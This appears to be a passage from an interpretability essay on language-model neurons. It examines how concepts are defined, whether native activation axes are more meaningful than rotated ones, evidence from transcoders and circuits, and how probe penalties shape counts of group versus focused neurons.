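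Two properties can also pick out the same words. Dalvi and colleagues found a cluster of words that end in "-est" and are also superlative adjectives. Sajjad and colleagues report that over 98 per cent of the clusters that matched a capitalisation pattern consisted of named entities. We cannot tell from the words alone whether such a cluster is based on spelling or meaning. Dalvi and colleagues give clusters like these both labels, which describes the words correctly but does not identify which property defines the cluster.

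New words can often settle the question. "Forest" ends in "-est" but isn't a superlative, and "most" is a superlative that doesn't end in "-est". "Yesterday" is capitalized at the start of a sentence but isn't a name. A function is more useful than a list here because it has a value for inputs that never occurred in the corpus. *Discussion of Dahlberg's theory of concepts and knowledge organization (KO)* quotes a similar idea from Rey, that an intension may determine an extension in all possible worlds, not just the actual one. If two rules agreed on every possible input, as "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" do, no activation could distinguish them.

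Membership in a concept can be a matter of degree. Stock describes Max Black's imaginary museum exhibit, a long row of objects that starts with a Chippendale chair and ends with a lump of wood, each slightly different from the next. Nobody can say where the chairs stop. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory replaces the boundary with a best example, or prototype, and an object belongs to the concept to the extent that it resembles the prototype. A word group that counts each item as either in or out loses this degree of membership. If a neuron's activation falls gradually along Black's row, any threshold will make the neuron seem to make mistakes on objects near the middle.

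A function with values between 0 and 1 can represent degrees, although Yan and colleagues define those values as probabilities. A value of 0.5 could be a probability, meaning that an annotator can't tell whether the object behind a curtain is a chair, or a degree, meaning that the object is in full view but only partly qualifies as a chair.

Dalvi and colleagues found that assigning new occurrences to the cluster with the nearest centre didn't work well, because the clusters had irregular shapes. A classifier trained on the clusters did better, with a precision of 75 per cent on held-out data. This suggests that distance from an average vector is a poor measure of how well a word fits a latent concept. Although a cluster's centre looks like a prototype, the result doesn't refute prototype theory, which is about human categories.

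Rosch's work also bears on the choice of tag set. People tend to prefer a middle level of description, such as "chair" over "furniture" or "kitchen chair", because it balances having few categories against making each one informative. As Stock notes, the best compromise depends on the purpose. A furniture catalogue needs finer categories than a list of economic sectors. The same seems true of tag sets and codebooks, so a result that holds at only one level of detail reflects that level as much as the model. Reporting several levels, as Sajjad and colleagues do, is a reasonable precaution.

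The choice of concept also affects neuron counts. Dalvi and colleagues needed 74 neurons to identify the semantic tag "person" but only 19 for a narrower latent concept they labelled "Muslim names". They conclude that finer concepts reveal more specialised neurons. But the comparison favours the latent concept, because a classifier trained on BERT's own clusters labelled the names, so BERT's neurons should separate them easily.

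Finally, some neurons track things that don't seem to be groups of words. The recurrent networks that Karpathy and colleagues studied had cells that tracked whether text was inside quotation marks and cells that tracked position in a line. Any word can appear inside quotation marks, so no list of dictionary words could match the quotation cells. A group of specific word occurrences could match them, and Dalvi and colleagues count words in a certain position of a sentence as a syntactic concept. They found 35 clusters in BERT's last layer that consisted mostly of the first words of sentences.

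Researchers have also extended word groups to cover whole texts. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) defines a positive-sentiment concept as the set of words that appear only in sentences labelled positive. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* treats the special token that represents a whole sentence as another word and clusters it with the rest.

These extensions work for anything that is either present or absent. They are less suitable for the line-position cell, whose value falls with each character. The cell appears to count, so dividing its range into a few groups, such as "near the start" and "near the end", would lose most of the count. A function that can take any numerical value would describe the cell better than a word group or a probability.

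Each reply makes the definition easier to defend and broader. If a concept can be any set of word occurrences that have something in common, including their location or the label of the sentence they appear in, the words do little to limit what counts as a concept.

### Concepts that people may not be able to describe

Barez and colleagues explicitly accept the broader definition, in which a concept is any "distinct, reusable unit" of information or knowledge that we can recognise as the same thing wherever it appears. It may be a familiar category, such as "a dog" or "words of praise", but it doesn't have to be understandable or have a natural human description.

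They deal with "bank" by separating the concept from the process of recognising it. A model may need the rest of the sentence to identify a particular use of "bank" as meaning a financial institution. After that, the information is the same as in any other sentence about a financial institution.

The best argument for this definition is that we have no strong reason to expect a model's categories to match ours. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing new words for those concepts. If only groups that people can describe counted as concepts, the analysis would exclude the 36 clusters in which Dalvi and colleagues' annotators found no meaning, even if BERT used them. Dalvi and colleagues say that BERT may have learned relations people can't comprehend.

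But people can lack a word for something and still be able to describe it. Stock mentions that German has a word for no longer being hungry, "satt", but none for no longer being thirsty. The second idea is still easy to explain. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate their proposal with new words that control the length and variety of a model's responses, which are both ordinary human concepts. The demonstration shows that a new word can help people control a model, but it doesn't include a concept that people lack.

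The definition's main weakness is that it excludes very little. It does exclude a list of occurrences chosen at random, since nothing in the list would help anyone recognise further members in new text. But it includes "whatever makes dimension 17 exceed 1", because we can identify that in any context by running the model.

With no limit on what counts as a concept, we can describe almost any neuron as either focused or polysemantic. If "academic citation, English dialogue, HTTP request or Korean text" is one concept, then the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues found is focused. And if "blue sky" and "blue car" are distinct concepts, then a neuron that fires only on the word "blue" and affects what the model says about blue things meets Barez and colleagues' own definition of polysemanticity.

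The word "distinct" in their definition might prevent this, but they don't provide a test for distinctness. Hewitt and colleagues offer some guidance when they say that a useful new word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey precise information. This resembles Rosch's middle level and has the same limitation, which is that usefulness depends on who is using the word.

A better test would be how the model uses the information. If later layers treat citations and Korean text differently, with the help of other neurons, then the four-part combination is not a single unit for the model, even though one neuron responds to all of it. If nothing later in the network could distinguish the four, as in Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron model, the combination could reasonably count as one concept. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers, has a similar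 requirement, since it defines concepts as interpretable features that the model uses. Requiring interpretability rules out the unfamiliar concepts that Barez and colleagues want to keep, but a definition could require that the model use a feature without requiring that the feature be interpretable.

If a concept must be something the model uses, even a well-established category may not qualify. Past-tense verbs are a concept for linguists, but they would be a concept *for BERT* only if the model treated them alike in some part of its computation. A corpus and a list of labels would therefore not be enough to establish that a model has a concept. Researchers would also have to change the model's activations and observe the effect.

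## Whether native axes carry more meaning than arbitrary directions

In the eight-word example, a 45-degree rotation made a perfect past-tense neuron look polysemantic. Researchers can run the same test on a real model by recording its activations, rotating the vectors, and checking whether the new axes match concepts less well than the *native axes*, in which the network stores its numbers. The rotation leaves all the distances between words unchanged, so if the match gets worse, the change of axes is the cause.

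The views predict different results when we score how well the single axes of a layer match some target, using the native axes, random rotations of them, and the rotation that gives the highest possible score. On the restrictive view, native axes should score higher than random ones in the MLP activations. In the residual stream, any difference should come only from the optimiser and the normalisation gains. The directional view predicts that the best rotation will score far above the native axes and, in its purest form, that native axes will do no better than random ones. The inclusive definition predicts nothing by itself, but ranking BERT's 9,984 dimensions, as Durrani and colleagues did, is only worthwhile if those dimensions carry more meaning than arbitrary ones.

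### Early tests on image classifiers

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether single neurons carry more meaning than arbitrary directions. They compared the images that most activated single neurons in image classifiers with the images that lay furthest along random directions in the same layer. The images in each set tended to share a theme. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* summarises the result, single neurons did not seem more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

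However, Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye, and people find themes easily. In 2017, Bau and colleagues instead used NetDissect, which scores the overlap between a unit's activations and labelled parts of images. When they rotated a layer's axes, fewer units matched a labelled concept, although the layer still held the same information.

These results are compatible. An arbitrary axis can match a group very well, as *b′* matched the nouns after the 45-degree turn, so some random directions should look meaningful. Bau and colleagues instead counted how many axes in a layer had a match, and found more among the native axes than among arbitrary ones.

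In the experiment by Brown and colleagues described earlier, later layers could not compensate for a rotation just before the nonlinear function. This shows that the network depends on its nonlinear function acting along particular axes, but not that anyone could say what those axes represent.

Brown and colleagues also compared axes between networks by pairing the neurons of two image classifiers one-to-one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total covariance. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed how well the neurons matched, and at all but the narrowest width, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones. Neurons matched much better when the two networks shared frozen early blocks.

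### Three claims about an axis

The statement that native axes are meaningful combines three claims. The first is that axes with similar response profiles *recur* across independently trained networks. The second is that axes *align with known properties*, such as grammatical number or sentiment. The third and strongest is that each axis has *one meaning* and responds to nothing unrelated to it.

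Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text could appear in every language model without having a single meaning. A neuron that responds only to sentiment might appear in just one model.

De Varda and colleagues (2026) tested the claims about recurrence and known properties on 12 language models from six families. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, two of LLaMA 3.2, three of Mamba (which is not a transformer), and one each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Pythia. The largest had 3 billion parameters. All the tests used the residual stream, where the architecture gives the least reason to expect meaningful axes.

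### Matching axes between language models

To test recurrence, de Varda and colleagues ran 627 sentences through two models. For each dimension of the target model, they found the single dimension of the source model whose activations correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. They chose these matches on 60 per cent of the sentences and measured the correlations on a separate 20 per cent. Then they rotated the source model's vectors and matched the dimensions again, averaging over ten random rotations.

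The average correlation with Pythia-160M, the reference for every comparison, was 0.27 in the native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive for all 12 pairs. Partial rotations gave scores in between. A second Pythia-160M, trained from a different random seed, matched the reference best (0.30), but its correlation fell about as much under rotation as the other models' did.

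Random axes score 0.25 partly because the procedure picks the best match among hundreds of candidates. Suppose a model's activations varied equally in all directions of a 768-dimensional space, and a target corresponded exactly to one of those directions. The best of 768 random axes would still have a correlation of about 0.12 with the target. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, and every random axis picks up some of that variation, which probably accounts for much of the rest of the score.

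They repeated the procedure with brain recordings, using as targets voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in the language areas of people who had read the same sentences in a scanner. After rotation, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. These correlations are small partly because the recordings are noisy. Even the most reliable voxels, which the researchers selected for this test, had correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131 with their own responses in another session.

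### Matching axes to linguistic properties

For known properties, de Varda and colleagues used three sets of paired examples and two sets of word ratings. The pairs contrast well-formed with ill-formed endings on made-up words, grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, and true with false categories, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". The ratings cover 13,372 words. One set measures how strongly people associate each word with senses such as sight and touch, and the other measures how pleasant, exciting and controllable they find what it refers to.

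| Property | Native score minus random score | Models in which native axes did better | Score of the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

Native axes had an advantage over arbitrary directions for every kind of property. Among the 12 grammatical phenomena in the sentence pairs, the advantage tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for purely structural contrasts.

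The last column shows the scores after the researchers learned a rotation that made the matches as strong as possible. In all 12 models, this rotation matched every target better than the native axes did, including other models and brain responses. The gap was large for other models and linguistic properties and smaller for brain responses.

For a single yes-or-no property, the best rotation only has to align one axis with the direction a linear probe would find. A large gap therefore means that a probe combining all the dimensions does much better than the best single dimension, as the directional view predicts.

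De Varda and colleagues also considered whether each property needed its own rotation. A single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks scored almost the same as the separate rotations, so the properties could share one set of axes. Sharing axes is not very demanding, because the 16 tasks contain 23 properties and even the smallest models have 768 axes.

Some important directions may also change from one token to the next. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) finds that, across 18 models, variation in the residual stream is organised around the direction for whichever token the model currently predicts. Such a direction can be important without lying on a native axis.

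### What "partially canonical" means

De Varda and colleagues call the native axes of language models *partially canonical* because these axes have better matches than random rotations of them do, though some rotations can improve the matches further.

The difference between 0.27 and 0.25 matters because it was positive in all 12 pairs. If native axes were arbitrary, each pair's difference would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance of all 12 having the same sign would be about 2 in 4,096. That somewhat overstates the evidence because the pairs aren't independent. All 12 include Pythia-160M, and four of the models are versions of GPT-2. But the average difference was also positive for every target at each of four depths in the network. All of this would be hard to explain by chance.

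The result contradicts the claim that residual axes are completely arbitrary, so methods based only on distances between vectors miss what distinguishes these axes from other directions.

But the gap gives little support for treating a single residual dimension as a unit. Judging by the squared correlations, a native axis explains roughly 7 per cent of the variance in its partner in another model, only slightly more than the 6 per cent for a random axis.

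The way the models spread information over their axes is a clearer sign of structure. De Varda and colleagues fitted a linear readout for each property and measured the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few dimensions carry most of the weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the native axes than on randomly rotated ones. This agrees with Durrani and colleagues' finding that a few hundred of BERT's neurons were nearly enough to predict parts of speech, though that is still far from one neuron per tag.

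The native advantage also grew during training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed in their random seed and the order of their training data, it averaged 0.003 before training, which is not reliably different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The architecture alone therefore contributes little. The advantage grew in all five model sizes tested, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and most of the growth came after 30,000 steps, or about 60 billion tokens.

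De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be responsible, possibly together with the MLPs. If a residual dimension receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it could inherit their response profiles, and if those neurons recur across models, the residual dimension would too. They did not test this explanation, but there is a theoretical reason to expect MLP neurons to recur.

### Why independently trained networks might share neurons

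Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that, under certain conditions, two networks that solve the same hard task must have matching neurons. Their argument is easiest to follow for ReLU, whose graph has a kink at zero.

Suppose linear maps (plus constants) convert one network's values into another's, both just before a layer of ReLUs and at the next layer. Linear maps can stretch or mix values, but they cannot create or remove kinks. Each kink that affects the next layer in one network must therefore have a counterpart in the other, so the individual neurons must match, up to a change of scale.

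The theorem covers only neurons that the task *uses*. For ReLU, this means that the neuron's input crosses zero on some of the task's data and that the next layer gives its output a non-zero weight. If any network of this design needs at least *m* used neurons in a layer to reach a given loss, and the first network's layer has *d* neurons, then

share of matching axes ≥ m / d

If a task needs at least 80 neurons in a layer of 100, the theorem guarantees that 80 per cent of the axes match, but the figure falls to 5 per cent if the task needs only five. A wide network has many more neurons than an easy task requires, so the theorem guarantees a match for only a small share of its axes. This may be why Brown and colleagues' image classifiers did not converge on the same neurons.

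The argument is promising for language models because predicting text is a hard task. But the theorem assumes that the networks already match up to a linear map, and real networks match only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi's version for approximate matches has weaker guarantees. The argument also does not explain the advantage for native axes that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream, because the residual stream has no element-wise nonlinear function.

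The evidence for recurring axes is stronger in perception. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes across people's brains, across artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. De Varda and colleagues report that native axes in these perceptual systems come much closer to the best rotation than those in language models. They suggest that a language model's hidden state must serve many purposes at once, from word endings to reasoning, which would favour mixing them.

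Recurring axes may also help a network perform its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers with an extra objective that pushed one layer's axes either towards or away from those of a reference network. For every layer they tried, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. However, their measure of alignment depended on what the whole layer represented as well as on its individual neurons, so pushing a network away from the reference could have damaged useful information unrelated to the axes.

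### Circuits of MLP activations

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many output dimensions a model needs to perform a task, and whether that number depends on where in the network one looks.

The researchers mainly tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is". Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the model's score for the wrong verb form from its score for the right one.

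A *circuit* here is a small set of output dimensions, each at a particular token, that may be responsible for the behaviour. To test one, Arora and colleagues set every other dimension of the same kind to its average value over a dataset and ran the rest of the model normally. If m is the model's preference for the right verb, then

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

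where "nothing" means that all the dimensions are at their averages. *Completeness* uses the same formula, but it replaces "circuit only" with "everything except the circuit". Faithfulness should be close to 1, because the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour. Completeness should be close to 0, because little of the behaviour should survive without the circuit. (A *low* score for completeness is therefore good, despite the name.)

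For example, suppose the whole model's preference for "are" is 4 points and falls to zero when all the dimensions are at their averages. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3.6 points, its faithfulness is 0.9. If everything except the circuit gives a preference of 0.2 points, the completeness score is 0.05.

Arora and colleagues first chose dimensions with Integrated Gradients, a standard method that estimates each dimension's effect on the output by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. With this method, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, even though Llama 3.1 8B has more than three times as many MLP activations per token (458,752) as MLP output dimensions (131,072).

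With this method, SAE units still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. The difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers when computing gradients. About 200 MLP activations were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. They used this simplification only to choose the neurons, and ran the final tests on the original model.

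The comparison between activations and outputs matters more for defining a neuron than the comparison with SAEs. Under the inclusive definition, an MLP's activations and its outputs are both neurons. A researcher looking at the outputs would conclude that the model spreads agreement over a very large number of neurons, while one looking at the activations could conclude that it uses a small fraction of them. The restrictive view explains this difference, because only the activations have a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues offer the same explanation as a hypothesis.

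However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rotating the axes. Each MLP output dimension is a weighted sum of 14,336 activations, so moving from activations to outputs also compresses the vector and shifts to a later point in the computation. The factor of 100 comes from Integrated Gradients, and RelP improved the results for MLP outputs as well.

Matching SAE units may also be weaker evidence for neurons than it appears. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with random baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and the two were about equal when used to edit a model's behaviour. If random baselines do nearly as well on such tests, matching an SAE does not show that neurons are good units. Circuit size is a different measure, though, and the comparison with MLP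 outputs does not depend on SAEs.

### Transcoder units that turn out to be neurons

Some of the best evidence for the native axes of MLPs comes from *transcoders*, which researchers designed to replace them. A transcoder, like the cross-layer version described earlier, imitates an MLP with sparse units. Ordinary training doesn't expose it to the activations inside the MLP, so it has no direct information about which directions the neurons use.

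In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They compared the directions each transcoder unit reads from and writes to with those of every MLP neuron. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units because, in these models' gated MLPs, the two respond to different input directions.

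Many transcoder units were each a near-copy of a single neuron, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 in both their reading and writing directions. These similarities are too high to be chance, because Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and the closest of 20,480 random directions to a given direction would typically have a similarity of less than 0.1.

Copies of neurons made up a minority of each transcoder's units, but in the later layers of most models they produced about half or more of all unit activations. In early layers there were usually very few. The copies were also the units that reappeared most reliably when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random seed:

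| Units in the transcoder | Units that reappeared with another seed | Of these, copies of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

These results suggest that the transcoder units that are reproducible across training runs are largely the neurons themselves. But the proportion that are neurons falls as transcoders grow, and in the largest one slightly more than half of the reproducible units were not. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not study what the other reproducible units in some of their transcoders represent.

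The result is also better evidence about how the MLP works than about what its neurons mean. An MLP computes its output by adding up the contributions of its neurons, so we might expect a network that imitates it well to recover them. Neurons are therefore real parts of the computation, as the restrictive view holds, but they need not correspond to any concept people know.

### Whether an axis has one meaning

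The evidence that each axis has one meaning is much weaker. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether an automated judge could distinguish texts that activated one unit from texts that activated others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units when they used only the texts with the highest activations, but the neurons' scores dropped noticeably when they sampled from the whole range. A neuron can therefore seem to have one meaning at its highest activations but respond to unrelated things at lower ones, much as Haider and colleagues found in their study of activation ranges.

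*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also sampled beyond the strongest activations. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate it. The accuracy was 0.565 to 0.667 for ordinary models and 0.866 for a model built so that only a few neurons could be active at once, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This suggests that sparse activity can make neurons easier to describe, even if not as cleanly interpretable as Bricken and colleagues had hoped.

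Neurons are especially unlikely to respond most strongly to specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detects each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they chose the unit that best separated texts with the phrase from texts without it. The text that most activated the chosen unit contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder units, but almost never for neurons. Yet the neurons separated the texts almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. A neuron can therefore carry a lot of information about a property without having that property as its meaning.

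All of this is consistent with the findings on recurrence and circuit size. As de Varda and colleagues point out, an axis can carry more information about a property than a random direction does and still respond to several other things. Polysemantic neurons are evidence against axes having only one meaning, but not evidence that the axes are arbitrary.

### An experiment that would settle the question

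The most useful next experiment would be to rotate the MLP activations in Arora and colleagues' agreement task and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers could rotate each layer's activations, set all but a few of the rotated coordinates to their averages, rotate the vector back, and let the model continue. This would separate the effect of the axes from the effects of compression and position in the network.

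If rotated circuits needed thousands of coordinates to match the performance of 200 neurons, this would show that the small circuits depend on the native axes, which would support the restrictive view. If random rotations gave equally small circuits, one of the best arguments for that view would fail. The researchers should also learn the rotation that gives the smallest circuits. If that rotation reduced 200 neurons to 20 coordinates on both the original task and new ones, it would show that neurons are better than arbitrary directions but not the best units available.

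The same models could be used to test recurrence by applying de Varda and colleagues' matching procedure to MLP activations from different random seeds. Every dimension should have the same variance before rotation. Otherwise, a few dimensions with extreme values would mix into every rotated axis and make the random axes look worse for reasons unrelated to meaning.

For the residual stream, researchers could train matched models with Adam and with an optimiser whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes, using a single normalisation gain in both. If the native axes lost their advantage without Adam, the optimiser would be the likely cause. If the advantage remained, the explanation based on MLP neurons would become more plausible.

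Testing whether a neuron has one meaning would require a different score. Researchers would have to describe each neuron, check the description over the neuron's whole range of activations, and do the same for random directions in the same layer. Szegedy and colleagues' images show why the random directions are necessary, since a plausible description is evidence for a neuron only if random directions don't get equally good descriptions.

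## When several neurons together represent a concept

Sajjad and colleagues define group neurons as a set of neurons that represents a concept "in combination", but they give no test for this. At least three situations fit the phrase. The neurons may be copies of one another, so any one would be enough. Each may carry part of the evidence, so their sum identifies the concept better than any single neuron does. Or each may be uninformative alone, although together they identify the concept perfectly.

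### Copies, partial contributors and joint information

The table illustrates the difference with two invented neurons. It lists their activations on a few equally common words and the best accuracy a classifier could reach.

| Case | Members of the word group | Non-members | One neuron, one threshold | Linear probe on both | Any classifier on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
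| Partial contributors | (1, 2), (2, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Joint information | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 50% | 75% | 100% |

In the case of joint information, a word belongs to the group if exactly one of the two neurons is active. Each neuron averages 0.5 on both members and non-members, so the Probeless ranking gives both neurons a score of zero. The best straight line classifies three of the four on/off combinations correctly, but a logistic regression trained on equal numbers of all four gives both neurons a weight of 0 and does no better than chance. The two neurons are also uncorrelated, so clustering by correlation would not group them together.

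Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove two results that explain this case. They consider ReLU units that read a vector and fire on one side of a flat boundary. For a finite set of points, a single unit can separate members from non-members only if the smallest convex region around the members does not touch the one around the non-members. Here those regions are the two diagonals of a square, which cross at (0.5, 0.5). Several units that must all fire together face a weaker condition, which is that no non-member lies inside the members' region. The example meets it, and two units are enough:

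u = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)

v = ReLU(1.5 − a − b)

Only the members activate both. Each unit fires on three of the four points and would look unselective if we examined it alone.

The sum u + v is 1 for members and 1.5 for non-members, so a linear probe on this new layer would succeed. The joint information in the earlier layer has become two partial contributors, u and v, in the new one. A researcher who finds no linear trace of a concept in one layer may therefore find a clear one in the next, even though the earlier layer already contained all the information.

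It is unclear how often language models store linguistic properties this way. Dalvi and colleagues' 2018 study of translation and language models cites earlier work in which non-linear classifiers showed similar trends to linear ones. This suggests that linear probes do not miss most of the information, although they could still miss some that neurons hold jointly, even if trends across layers or models are similar.

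Partial contributors are probably more important in practice, because many weak ones can add up to a reliable signal. Suppose a neuron's average activation is half a standard deviation higher on members than on non-members, and its activations are normally distributed in both classes. The best threshold on this neuron classifies about 60 per cent of cases correctly. If 100 such neurons vary independently within each class, the average of their sum is five standard deviations higher on members than on non-members, and a threshold on the sum is correct 99.4 per cent of the time. But if the 100 neurons are copies, they all make the same errors, and a threshold on the sum is still correct only about 60 per cent of the time.

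One way to test whether a set of neurons represents a concept as a group is to check whether the full set predicts the concept on new data better than any smaller subset does. Neurons that copy each other fail this test, while partial contributors and jointly informative neurons pass. We can then tell the last two apart by comparing a linear probe with a non-linear classifier.

The test needs a tolerance for small differences in accuracy. Radford and colleagues' famous sentiment unit classified film reviews slightly less accurately than all the network's units together. With no tolerance, it would count as only part of a group, but it counts as a focused neuron if we ignore differences of less than a percentage point.

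### How a probe's penalty can create a group

Most studies have not used a test like this. They train one probe on all the neurons and read the answer off its weights. Dalvi and colleagues train a logistic regression to predict, for example, a word's part of speech, and minimise

prediction loss + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where each θ is a weight that connects one neuron to one label. The term with λ₁ is an L1 penalty and the term with λ₂ is an L2 penalty. To find the neurons for a label, the researchers sort them by the absolute size of their weights and take neurons from the top until these account for a set share of the total. When they count neurons per concept, this share is 25 per cent.

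The penalties affect what such a count means. Suppose two identical neurons need a combined weight of 2. The L1 penalty is |2| + |0| = 2 if one neuron gets all the weight and |1| + |1| = 2 if they share it equally, so every split into non-negative weights has the same L1 penalty. The L2 penalty is 2² + 0² = 4 if one neuron gets all the weight and 1² + 1² = 2 if they share it equally, so it always produces an equal split. With L1 alone, if one neuron's activations are just 1 per cent larger, that neuron can get all the weight because it needs slightly less to produce the same result.

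Sajjad and colleagues describe L1 penalties as a way to find a few specialised neurons and L2 penalties as a way to find group neurons. But when neurons are copies of each other, the penalty determines how the probe divides weight among them, and the result doesn't show which of these is present. Two researchers using different penalties could therefore study the same network and report a focused neuron in one case and a group in the other.

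Dalvi and colleagues combine the L1 and L2 penalties (the elastic net) to allow for both focused neurons and correlated groups. This is a sensible compromise, but the L2 term still spreads weight equally across identical neurons. Suppose a network stored a concept in 40 identical neurons and nowhere else. The probe would give them equal weights, and the reported count would be 10, the number needed to reach 25 per cent of the total weight, even though any one of them carries all the information.

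Accuracy is not enough to determine which penalty is right. On English parts of speech, the probe scored 94.01 per cent with no penalty, 93.41 per cent with a small L1 penalty (λ₁ = 0.00001) and 93.71 per cent with a larger L2 penalty (λ₂ = 0.001). Dalvi and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001.

Probe weights also depend on the scale of the activations. A neuron with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect, and the variance of activations differs greatly between layers. Sajjad and colleagues recommend rescaling every neuron to the same mean and variance before training a probe. This removes differences of scale but does not correct for copies.

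### Too many groups to search

We could avoid penalties by trying every possible set of neurons and keeping the smallest one that predicts the concept well enough. But there are about 1.9 × 10²² ways to choose 10 neurons from a layer of 768, and a computer that checked a billion sets per second would need almost 600,000 years to try them all. Sajjad and colleagues note that the equivalent search by ablation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and that all the practical alternatives are approximations.

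These approximations fail in different cases. A greedy search starts with the best single neuron and keeps adding whichever neuron helps most. It misses neurons that are informative only together, because each scores at chance on its own. Leave-one-out methods start with all the neurons and remove one at a time. They handle joint information well, since removing any of the neurons involved ruins the prediction, but they miss copies, because removing one copy changes nothing while another remains.

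Using both methods would therefore be more informative than using either alone. Researchers could also search small groups exhaustively. A layer of 768 neurons has only 294,528 pairs, and a single processor could test them all in about three and a half days at one second per pair. The 75 million triples would take over two years, but the work is easy to divide between machines. With so many candidates, some groups will look informative by chance, so researchers would have to check the best ones on new data.

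### What researchers found in recurrent networks and BERT

Dalvi and colleagues counted how many neurons it took to reach 25 per cent of the weight for each category of word in recurrent translation models. They found that closed word classes need few neurons and open classes need many. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen, while full stops, question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions took fewer than 10. The names of months took only a couple. The ten words that most activated one neuron were nine months and "presidential".

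The same study also shows that neurons outside the top few can still carry the information. For English parts of speech in the translation model, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom 10 per cent of neurons and measured the probe's accuracy with its original weights and after retraining.

| Neurons kept | Accuracy with original weights | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
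| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

A low rank is weak evidence that a neuron has no information about a concept. The bottom neurons seem almost useless with the probe's original weights, but after retraining they are only 8.5 percentage points behind the top ones. The original probe gave them little weight because better neurons were available. Much of the information in the bottom neurons may be the identity of the word, which is nearly enough to predict its tag.

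Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) come closer to testing for focused neurons in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They examined 15 models that translated English into five languages and scored how well each neuron detected whether a word was inside brackets or quotation marks. In 13 models, the best neuron had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) between 0.54 and 0.76, while the second best reached at most 0.44. In the other two models, the top two neurons scored almost the same, at 0.37 and 0.35 in one and 0.38 and 0.36 in the other. The same property can therefore have one clear best neuron in some networks and none in others, even when they share an architecture, so "focused" describes how a particular network stores a concept, and we should not expect it to apply to that concept in every network.

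In 2020, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared how many dimensions fastText and BERT need to capture a grammatical property such as number or tense. According to Sajjad and colleagues' survey, fastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed vector, needed two, while BERT needed up to 35 to do as well. The survey also reports that the 2020 method needs a greedy search to find groups of dimensions. Such a search can miss a smaller set, so 35 is best read as an upper limit. The difference is still large, and it seems plausible that BERT spreads grammar more widely because its vectors must also represent the context.

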